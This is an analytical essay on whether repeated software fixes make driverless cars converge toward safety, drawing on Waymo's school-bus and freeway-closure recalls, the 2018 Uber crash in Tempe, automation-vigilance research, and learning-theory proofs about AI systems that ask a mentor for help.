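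## Fixes that fail, fixes that spread, and new failures from a changing world

Real repairs can fail or cause new faults, and the world keeps changing while engineers make them. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars twice kept making mistakes that an earlier software recall was meant to correct. These cases don't settle whether correction converges, because one good repair can also remove failures that nobody has seen yet. Convergence depends on whether engineers remove types of failure faster than repairs and the changing world add them.

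### How many failures one fault can cause

Suppose each attempt at a fix works with probability *p*. If it doesn't work, the same failure will happen again. Suppose also that each attempt introduces *b* new failure types on average, and that each of these will eventually cause a failure of its own. Every failure then leads, on average, to

*m* = 1 − *p* + *b*

later ones. Those lead to *m*² more, then *m*³, and so on. If *m* is less than 1, the total, counting the first failure, is

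1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) = 1/(*p* − *b*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, each failure leads to an average of 0.5 more. A system that starts with 100 faults will have 100 failures, then 50, then 25, and so on, for a total of about 200, or two per original fault.

| Chance a fix works (*p*) | New types per fix (*b*) | Later failures per failure (*m*) | Total failures per original fault |
|---|---|---|---|
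| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | No finite average |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | Can grow without limit |

Mathematicians call this a branching process and also use it to model epidemics. The average total is finite only if *b* is less than *p*. If the two are equal, the chain still ends eventually, but it can run so long that the average total is infinite. If *b* is larger, the chain may never end.

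Failed fixes do little harm by themselves, as long as engineers keep trying. If each fix works with probability *p*, a failure type that occurs λ times per mile disappears at a rate of *p*λ instead of λ. The residual failure rate after *t* miles is therefore what perfect fixes would have reached after *pt* miles. A developer whose fixes work 80% of the time needs 25% more driving to reach any given failure rate, however heavy the tail of rare failures.

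This assumes that each new attempt has an independent 80% chance of success. Engineers might instead be able to fix 80% of failure types reliably and the other 20% not at all. The failure rate would then level off at the combined rate of the types they can't fix. First attempts would succeed 80% of the time in both cases, so the developer could tell the two apart only from the results of second and third attempts.

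New failure types also differ in how often they occur. If the targeted failure occurs at rate λ, a fix lowers the expected failure rate by *p*λ and raises it by *b* times the average rate of the types it introduces. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3 and the new types each occur an average of once every 10 million miles. A fix helps only if the failure it targets occurs more often than about once every 27 million miles. For rarer failures, the fix would probably add more risk than it removed, and a sensible developer would leave them alone unless they were severe. If testing before release catches two-thirds of the new types, *b* falls to 0.1, and a fix helps with any failure that occurs more often than once every 80 million miles.

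### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Waymo on October 17, 2025, after one of the company's cars passed a stopped bus in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools eventually recorded nine such violations. Austin had more, and all 519 of its school district's buses carried cameras.

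On November 5, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district replied in a letter of November 20 that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's assurance (Austin ISD, 2025). It demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

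Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17 and said it believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said "another two or three violations" followed. On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars.

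By mid-January 2026, the district's count had reached 24. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus on January 12 but drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Another car passed a bus on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. A few days later, Wired reported that the district's attempt to help train the cars had not worked.

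In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

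The first repair didn't remove the failure, but it may have made it rarer. Austin recorded five violations in the eight weeks after its November letter, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before, although those eight weeks included the winter holiday. The drop fits the "material improvement" that Waymo claimed in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. It fits less well with NHTSA's statement, because at least 14 of Austin's first 24 violations came before November 5. NHTSA presumably counted later incidents or incidents in other cities, but it keeps the total confidential.

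Waymo's claim about citations, if complete, is better evidence than it may seem. Because schools close for the summer, the period from April to early November contains only about 20 weeks of term, but at the winter rate Austin alone would have had about 12 more violations in that time. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, against the 19 violations that the district had documented. At that ratio, Waymo would have expected about five citations, and the chance of getting none would be below 1%. Waymo may therefore have fixed the failure on a later attempt, which would mean the repair was slow but not impossible.

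Several things could explain why the early attempts fell short. Waymo said the parking-lot session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", but a parking lot lacks the traffic of a street. On January 12, the bus was stopped on a road with four through lanes and a turning lane, and other vehicles kept driving past it. There may also have been more than one type of failure. The defect Waymo recalled made cars slow or stop and then continue, whereas Hafezizadeh said that some didn't stop at all. Koopman points out that, near a school, the meaning of a stop sign can depend on small differences in its position. A driver must stay stopped while the sign on a bus is extended but should ignore it when it is folded back.

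Human drivers also pass Austin's buses illegally, a little over 7,000 times a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on January 12. The annual figure used to be 10,000 to 12,000, and Hafezizadeh attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. Cars that share software can keep repeating a violation across the country until a fix works, and then they all improve at once.

### Freeway construction zones

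In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities in May and, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the recall filing described more than a dozen incursions, and Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year.

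The failures also returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Three more closed-lane incidents occurred on November 9.

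On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the Burlingame incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

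On November 20, Waymo announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a repair, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. In one collision, a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had already finished the repair for this second recall on November 6.

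Waymo replied that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and were "largely isolated", and that it was working with the department to resume service. It also points to its cars' low crash rate. Incursions may well be rare per freeway trip, but "isolated" is a poor description of 11 incidents in 40 days after a recall for much the same behaviour, and the state complained that they kept happening.

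Outsiders can't tell whether the June repair failed or whether it worked and the autumn incidents belonged to new failure types. A ramp closed with signs and a lane closed in the middle of a freeway may give the software quite different inputs. In the branching model, failed repairs and new failure types add to later failures in the same way, the first through 1 − *p* and the second through *b* or through faults that were already there. But they call for different responses. Engineers can retry a narrow repair that failed, but if every kind of closure is a separate failure type, they need a repair that covers closures in general.

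For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways, which almost certainly prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers notes that the company responded to an earlier problem with flooded roads in a similar way. This narrows the operating domain without fixing the fault, and it also removes driving that engineers could learn from. Koopman gives the example of training that avoids construction zones and therefore contains few workers in high-visibility vests. To keep learning, Waymo still tests on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel again as safety drivers.

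### How one repair can cover many cases

Both cases involve repairs that covered too little, but a repair can also cover more than engineers intended. Suppose that each successful fix removes the failure that prompted it and *s* other types that have not yet appeared. Each failure then changes the number of hidden types by

*b* − *p*(1 + *s*)

on average. Take a developer with *p* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, who would never finish if fixes were narrow. If each successful fix also removes one hidden relative, so that *s* = 1, the number of hidden types falls by 0.6 with every failure. The advantage lasts only while there are relatives left to remove, but it can turn a losing process into a winning one.

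Waymo's recalls may contain an example of several problems that one fix could solve. Some of its cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The recall over hand-directed traffic also concerned cars that failed to stay stopped. If the software failed to retain the reason for stopping in both cases, one repair could cover buses, police officers, crossing guards and road workers directing traffic with signs. If the causes were separate, each would need its own repair. Waymo's engineers could test for a shared cause by checking whether a fix for one problem also changed the cars' behaviour in the other.

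Learned software can also improve without anyone diagnosing a particular failure. In a 2025 study of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, Waymo researchers used 500,000 hours of driving to train models to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. The models' error fell as training compute grew, following a power law, as it does for language models. Performance also improved in closed-loop tests, in which a simulated car follows its own plans and its actions affect what happens next.

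This supports the advocates of convergence, because a model that is better at predicting traffic generally should handle some situations that no engineer has listed. However, the researchers measured average performance, and most driving is ordinary, so a model's average can improve while it still drives past stopped school buses. A larger model could also bring back a failure that engineers had removed from a smaller one. Returns on computing power also diminish, as they do with mileage.

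Simulation also spreads corrections, by producing failures before they happen on a road. In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model, a program that generates realistic scenes and continues them as the car moves. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and the distance measurements of laser sensors. Engineers can change the scene with a written description, a new road layout or a different action by the car. Waymo's examples, which included a tornado and an elephant, show the range of scenes the model can generate, but not how many failures it finds or how well results in simulation predict results on the road.

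Even a limited simulator could save a lot of driving. Suppose it can reproduce the failure types behind 90% of the residual failure rate, and engineers find and fix all of them. The rate falls tenfold. If the tail exponent is 0.5, a developer who waited for failures on the road would need 100 times the total mileage to get the same reduction. After that, more simulation of the same kind won't lower the rate, because the remaining 10% of failures involve things the simulator leaves out.

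Simulation can also lower *b*, since engineers can rerun every old scenario before releasing new software. This helps even if the simulator never produces anything unexpected. In the example with *p* = 0.8, lowering *b* from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the total from two failures per original fault to about 1.4.

The freeway incidents show that finding a failure is sometimes easier than fixing it. Waymo had its world model by February and more than a dozen real incursions to study by June, and a closed lane is much easier to anticipate than an elephant. Its cars still drove into closed lanes in October and November. Either the repair didn't generalize from the known cases or the tests failed to reveal that it hadn't. Better simulation could help with both, but only if the simulated closures vary in the ways real closures do.

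Koopman also wants companies to act the first time they see an edge case, and to prepare for inevitable ones that have not happened yet. He compares robotaxis with aviation, which did not become safe by waiting for planes to crash before fixing problems. California similarly requires Waymo to provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before they return to the state's freeways. This is a much broader test than showing that the cars would now get through the closure at Burlingame.

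### New failures from a changing world

Suppose now that every repair works and introduces nothing new, but changes in the world create new failure types at a rate of *a* per million miles. Each type causes failures at a rate of λ per million miles, and engineers fix it after the first one. Each type can also disappear before it causes a failure, for instance because roadworks end or a fashion passes, at a rate of μ per million miles.

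If *H* types are hidden at some moment, *a* new ones arrive over the next million miles and (λ + μ)*H* leave. The number stops changing when these are equal, at *H* = *a*/(λ + μ). Each hidden type causes λ failures per million miles, so the failure rate settles at

*a*λ/(λ + μ)

Suppose one new type appears every million miles, and each type causes a failure once every 10 million miles and lasts 5 million miles on average. Then *a* is 1, λ is 0.1 and μ is 0.2. A third of the new types cause a failure before they disappear, so the fleet fails once every 3 million miles, no matter how long engineers keep correcting it.

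If new types never disappear by themselves, μ is zero and the failure rate settles at *a*. Each type then causes exactly one failure sooner or later, and making the types rarer only postpones those failures. Imperfect repairs raise the floor to

*a*λ/((*p* − *b*)λ + μ)

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. With *p* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the fleet in the example would fail once every 2.5 million miles. If μ were zero, the floor would be *a*/(*p* − *b*), which is twice what it would be with perfect repairs.

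This is less bad for convergence than it looks, because many changes happen over time regardless of how many miles a fleet drives. Suppose a set of cities produces ten new failure types a month, each of which causes a failure once every 10 million miles and lasts 20 months on average. If each type were perfectly repaired after its first failure, a fleet driving 16 million miles a month, close to Waymo's pace in February 2026, would have about 9.7 failures a month, or one every 1.65 million miles. A fleet ten times as large would still have only about ten a month, or one every 16 million miles. The larger fleet finds each new type sooner, and each repair then protects ten times as many cars.

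Expansion to new cities can cancel this benefit. If ten times the mileage came from ten times as many cities, each with its own new failure types, the failure rate per mile would not change. Real cities share many changes, such as new vehicle designs, so expansion should cancel only part of the benefit. A new city also has long-standing local conditions that cause types of failure new to the car. Engineers can fix these once, so they raise the failure rate temporarily, while continuing changes in the city raise the floor on that rate. Waymo now carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, and it had freeway service in only five of them before November.

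Many of these local surprises are customs. The car on Interstate 280 met what Californians call a traffic break, in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind it. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the motoring journalist Hogan had never heard of one before moving to the state, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time. A driver with that much common sense adds little to *a* by moving to a new state. Koopman, who works in Pittsburgh, lists other local customs, such as putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

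Some of his examples, including Halloween and the first day of school, happen only once a year. Engineers can't ignore them because they recur, but if a fix fails, engineers have to wait a year to test the next one, unless a simulation or staged event can stand in for the real one.

Hogan expects companies to solve such problems as they come, "recall by recall". That expectation is reasonable for any one custom, though the school bus and freeway cases show that a problem can persist after a recall. But if streets and habits keep changing, even a developer who solves each problem will have more to solve, so the recalls may not stop.

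The developer causes some of the change. Software updates that improve comfort, speed or fuel use can introduce failures, as can repairs and new sensors. Waymo's November recalls covered both its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, so engineers need to know that a repair works on each. A company could lower *a* by updating less often, but it would also deliver repairs more slowly. It could separate urgent repairs from optional improvements and test the improvements for longer.

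A floor above zero can still be below the accepted bar, so a company might remove its drivers, but it would still need its engineers. In the example with ten new failure types a month, as long as the cities kept changing, the larger fleet's engineers would have about ten failures a month to fix if every repair were perfect, and about 20 if *p* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3.

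## Catching the failure: human attention and machines that ask for help

Engineers can correct a failure only after someone or something has noticed it. The earlier calculations of how fast the failure rate falls assumed that every failure is noticed, but people miss failures, and they tend to miss more of them as a system improves. One remedy is a system that detects when it is in difficulty and asks for help. Researchers have proved that, under strong assumptions, such a system can need help less and less often, which is the strongest theoretical case for convergence.

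### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose people notice each failure with probability *d*, and engineers permanently fix a failure type the first time somebody notices it. Noticed failures of type *i* then occur *d*λᵢ times per mile, so the chance that the type is still unfixed after *t* miles is e^(−*d*λᵢ*t*). The residual failure rate becomes

*R*(*t*) = Σ λᵢ e^(−*d*λᵢ*t*)

This is the rate that perfect detection would have reached after *dt* miles. If people notice half of all failures, the developer needs twice as much driving to reach any given rate. If, in addition, only 80% of fixes work, the two probabilities multiply to 0.4, and the developer needs 2.5 times as much.

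This kind of delay is tolerable, but some types of failure are much harder to notice than others. In Koopman's hypothetical system, each of 100 failure types occurs once every 100 million miles. If people always notice 90 of the types and never notice the other ten, then after a billion miles engineers have almost certainly fixed all 90, and no new failures appear in the log. The other ten types still cause a failure once every 10 million miles, and will continue to until someone notices them.

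People usually notice a crash, but a car that illegally passes a school bus leaves no damage. Austin's school district could count these violations because all its buses carried cameras. In a district without cameras, the same violations might never have reached Waymo's engineers.

### Why people notice less as systems improve

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described the problem in industrial plants long before anyone tested robotaxis. She points out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they "cannot think how to automate", including watching for rare faults. She cites vigilance experiments by Mackworth (1950), which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

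A safety driver has more to look at than a dial that hardly moves, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But the driver is watching for the car's mistakes, which become rarer with every successful fix.

Bainbridge found weaknesses in the obvious remedies. A plant can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. It can stage failures to keep operators alert, but they will then stop trusting the system. It can install alarms, which she considers necessary, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

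Even an operator who notices the fault may not be ready to take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no such preparation and may be out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

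In a simple model of a correction loop with fading attention, the chance of noticing a failure falls in proportion to the failure rate. People watching a car that fails a tenth as often are a tenth as likely to notice each failure. With a power-law tail, each tenfold cut in the failure rate then takes ten times the increase in mileage that it would with constant attention. At a tail exponent of 0.5, for example, total mileage has to grow 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold. The recorded failure rate also overstates the progress, because it falls a hundredfold whenever the real rate falls tenfold.

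Real human attention does not necessarily follow this rule. Software such as Waymo's Critic can search driving records without the boredom that affects human reviewers, but it can still miss failures it has not learned to recognise.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a safety driver whose job was to catch this kind of failure.

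The NTSB found that the driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes and had been looking at a personal phone throughout the trip. It also reported, based on the car's data, that the driver started to steer left 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car was going 39 miles per hour, so it traveled about a foot in that time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this order of blame, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the vehicle had completed the test route 72 times without incident.

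The crash is imperfect evidence for Mackworth's limit, because 19 minutes is less than half an hour and looking at a phone is different from staring at the road without taking it in. It better fits Bainbridge's broader point that operators do not effectively monitor a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. Uber's cars did fail in ways that people noticed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, most of them minor. But Uber had about 40 cars in Tempe alone, so there was less than one incident per car, and an individual driver could have gone for months without seeing one.

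Green's account and the NTSB's can both be true. A driver can be at fault for looking at a phone even if the company is also at fault for relying on a kind of attention that few people can sustain. The company's mistake matters more for a correction loop, because a replacement driver would face the same dull task.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance avoids this problem because the car alerts a person when it needs help. An assistant who serves many cars also gets regular requests, even if each car rarely sends one. This depends on the car requesting help at the right moment and the person answering correctly.

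At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus picking up students from the opposite side of East Oltorf Street. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. Another vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The weather was clear, and nobody was hurt.

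The software correctly stopped and asked for help, but the human assistant's answer led to a violation. The NTSB was still investigating in March and had not explained why the assistant answered wrongly. The passing traffic may have made the signals seem inactive, but that is a guess.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward Markey's office, seven companies had assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances, and it raises the possibility that a slow connection was to blame. That seems unlikely, because Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States, and a bus's stop arms normally stay out much longer.

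A simpler explanation is that a car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has already established, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. If it asks because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the wrong answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that is unsure of the colour of a traffic light. He sets out four conditions for remote help to be safe:

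1. The car has to know when to ask.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may require seeing what happened before the call, such as a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
4. The company has to keep assistants' dangerous mistakes acceptably rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often can't correct them.

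In Austin, the car met the first condition. It was stationary, so the third probably wasn't the problem either. The second or the fourth failed, and perhaps both. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, a set of slides (Koopman, 2026), adds that the car has to reduce the danger before it calls and stay safe if the connection fails.

The first condition is the hardest to check from outside. The Waymo cars that struck the towed pickup in Phoenix had wrongly predicted its motion, and when a car assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, nothing triggers a request for help. Koopman considers this a large unsolved problem.

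### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

A remote assistant's answer resolves one situation. The system needs people less only if it also learns from such answers, and it learns more from some situations than from others.

The simplest way to teach a machine to drive is to record an expert and train the machine to copy the expert. The expert rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the machine makes a small mistake, it enters a situation the expert never showed it, where it is likely to make another.

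*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs in a share ε of the expert's situations could make up to *T*²ε mistakes on average over *T* steps, instead of *T*ε. With an error rate of one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, that could mean up to 100 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

In their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the expert drives first and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data so far and drives again. Each round adds the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to.

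The researchers tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. A kart trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. With an earlier method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger guarantees that the learner will do worse than the expert by at most about *uT*ε plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best policy available to the learner, measured in the situations the learner reached during training. If even that policy copies the expert badly, more rounds won't help. *u* is the most that one wrong action can worsen overall performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps. When a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and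 the guarantee is then no better than the one for simple copying.

In the game, a kart that fell off the track returned to the middle of it. A car that hits a pedestrian cannot undo the collision, so its developer needs the expert's answer before the mistake. The guarantee also assumes that the learner will face the same kinds of situations after training as during it. Within those limits, DAgger shows that human teaching can end, because the finished policy runs without the expert.

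### Proofs that questions can become rare

When mistakes are irreversible, a learner with no help or prior knowledge has no safe way to begin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo the choice. A mentor who knows the right action solves this problem, but the learner still has to learn from the mentor without asking at every step.

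*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized learner that asks a mentor for help. The learner keeps many models of the world and weights each by how well it fits the evidence. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Before each action, it also samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor would do much better according to these samples, or if every available policy has the lowest possible worst-case value.

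Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability one, the learner eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help tends to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, it keeps a model that matches the true world except that all reward ends once the event occurs. Past experience can't refute that model, so the learner avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. Nobody has to list possible disasters in advance, as long as they belong to a broad class that the learner's models can represent.

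In Cohen and Hutter's result, the chance of asking for help tends to zero, but they give no bound on how long it takes to fall below, say, one in a thousand.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do give rates in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help, and each action carries some chance of catastrophe. They first prove that the task is impossible in general. If the learner asks in a vanishing share of steps, its chance of catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide all situations into sections so that an answer in one reveals nothing about the others, and there are too many sections to ask about. This matches the pessimist's view that failure types never run out and every fix is narrow.

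The task becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn from examples. The learner asks the mentor for help at a small, random share of steps and uses the answers to learn the rule. It also asks whenever a situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the learner is considering. The random questions keep mistakes infrequent, and the others ensure that any mistake happens in a situation close to a familiar one, where it should do little harm.

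Suppose a single number describes each situation. If the planned run is 1,000 times longer, the proof allows roughly ten times as many mistakes, but each adds only a hundredth as much risk, so the total risk beyond the mentor's falls to a tenth of what it was. The number of questions rises about 316-fold, so their share of all steps falls to roughly a third of what it was.

The 2025 paper extends the result to a learner that must also do its job well and whose actions affect the situations it meets later. Its limit on questions is lower than in the 2024 paper, but its limit on the extra risk of catastrophe is somewhat higher. Both limits depend heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over *T* steps, the limit on the number of questions grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The table shows how much *T* must grow for this limit, as a share of all steps, to fall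 tenfold.

| Dimensions (*n*) | Increase in steps for a tenfold lower share | Increase in the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 1 million times | 100,000 times |
| 5 | 1 trillion times | 100 billion times |
| 10 | 10²² times | 10²¹ times |

A street scene surely needs more than ten numbers, so the guarantee offers a driverless-car company almost nothing within any realistic mileage. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on constant questioning when *n* is large. But these bounds are for the worst case, in which a learner starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. They expect that a learner with existing data could do much better, and a car company has a great deal of data. The proofs establish that a machine can learn enough to stop needing help in a dangerous world, but they don't predict how soon a car will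 do so.

### Testing the assumptions on driving

The proofs allow a poor mentor, but they compare the learner with the mentor rather than with perfect behavior, so a driverless car would need a good mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. Suppose a fleet's cars ask for help once every 1,000 miles, and assistants answer one question in 1,000 wrongly. The fleet would then get one wrong answer every million miles, or about four a week at the rate Waymo was driving in February 2026. Most of these would probably be harmless, but a safe mentor would not have given the Austin answer.

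Cohen and Hutter's protection against new kinds of disaster also depends on the mentor. It covers only events that have never happened, so one mistake by the mentor can remove it. If their learner had driven past the bus on the assistant's advice and its reward had continued as before, it would have learned that passing a stopped bus does not cause disaster.

The mentor must also answer before the learner acts. Koopman notes that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 950 feet in ten seconds. The proofs therefore apply much better to a car that can stop and wait than to one that has to swerve.

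Recognising an unfamiliar situation is harder still. The 2024 and 2025 methods both measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones, and the 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem. People can sometimes sense that something is odd without knowing why. Koopman once slowed down instead of driving between a person at the roadside and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of the road. The dog was upright because it was straining against a leash he couldn't see. A detector that recognised an ordinary person and an ordinary dog might not have triggered a request for help.

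When a car fails without detecting that it needs help, it doesn't ask for any, so *d* in the detection formula is zero for that failure type unless somebody else notices. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' method are a partial remedy because they also cover situations that seem familiar. A company could similarly have people review a random sample of ordinary driving.

If reviewers checked one mile in every 1,000 at random and recognised every failure they saw, it would take about 100 million miles of driving, on average, to find a failure that happens once every 100,000 miles. At four million miles a week, that would take about six months. A failure that happens once every 100 million miles would take about 480 years to find, so random review works only for fairly common failures.

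The two papers on asking for help also assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Koopman's stop signs seem to violate this, since a small difference in who is holding the pole changes what the car should do. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection with a medical example. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray grows from 3 to 3.1 millimetres, a good description of the two spots should represent them as very different. A good description could also distinguish two stop signs in this way, but a system that could produce it would already have solved much of the problem.

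Other assumptions fit driving in part:

- The learner must know a class of rules that contains the mentor's. A neural network of fixed size defines such a class, but nobody knows whether it contains a good driver's judgement. Cohen and Hutter similarly require the true world and the true mentor to be among the learner's models.
- The 2025 paper assumes that the learner sees everything relevant. In traffic, a parked van can hide a child.
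- The mentor's rule must stay the same. Traffic itself may change, which is a real strength of the 2024 and 2025 results, but the limit on questions rises as situations become more varied. If they keep spreading out fast enough, the share of questions need not fall.
- The learner needs enough computing power. Cohen and Hutter's design is impractical except with very simple models, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

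Cars might still learn to manage without help despite these gaps. A practical system might succeed without meeting the conditions of any theorem, just as a person learns to drive without a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. But a company can't use the proofs as evidence that its cars will eventually stop asking for help.

### A vanishing share can be an unlimited number

Even if every assumption held, the learner might never stop asking questions. Suppose the chance that it asks at step *t* is 1/√*t*. The share of steps on which it asks then tends to zero, but the total number of questions grows without limit. After a million steps, it has asked about 2,000 questions, or on 0.2% of steps. After 100 million, it has asked about 20,000, or on 0.02% of steps.

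If the chance of asking fell as 1/*t*² instead, the questions would eventually stop, as failures did in the invented fleet whose chance of failure fell that fast. Cohen and Hutter proved only that the chance tends to zero, which is consistent with either pattern. In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 method, the number of random questions alone grows without limit as the planned run gets longer.

Even if a company always needs at least one assistant, it can still benefit greatly from a falling share, because each assistant can serve more cars.

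The remaining questions may also be harder to answer. Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the easy parts of a person's job and can make the hard parts harder. As cars learn to handle simple cases, assistants will get less practice on them, and confusing cases will make up a larger share of their work, so their error rate could rise even as questions per mile fell. The proofs rule this out by assuming that the mentor follows the same policy throughout.

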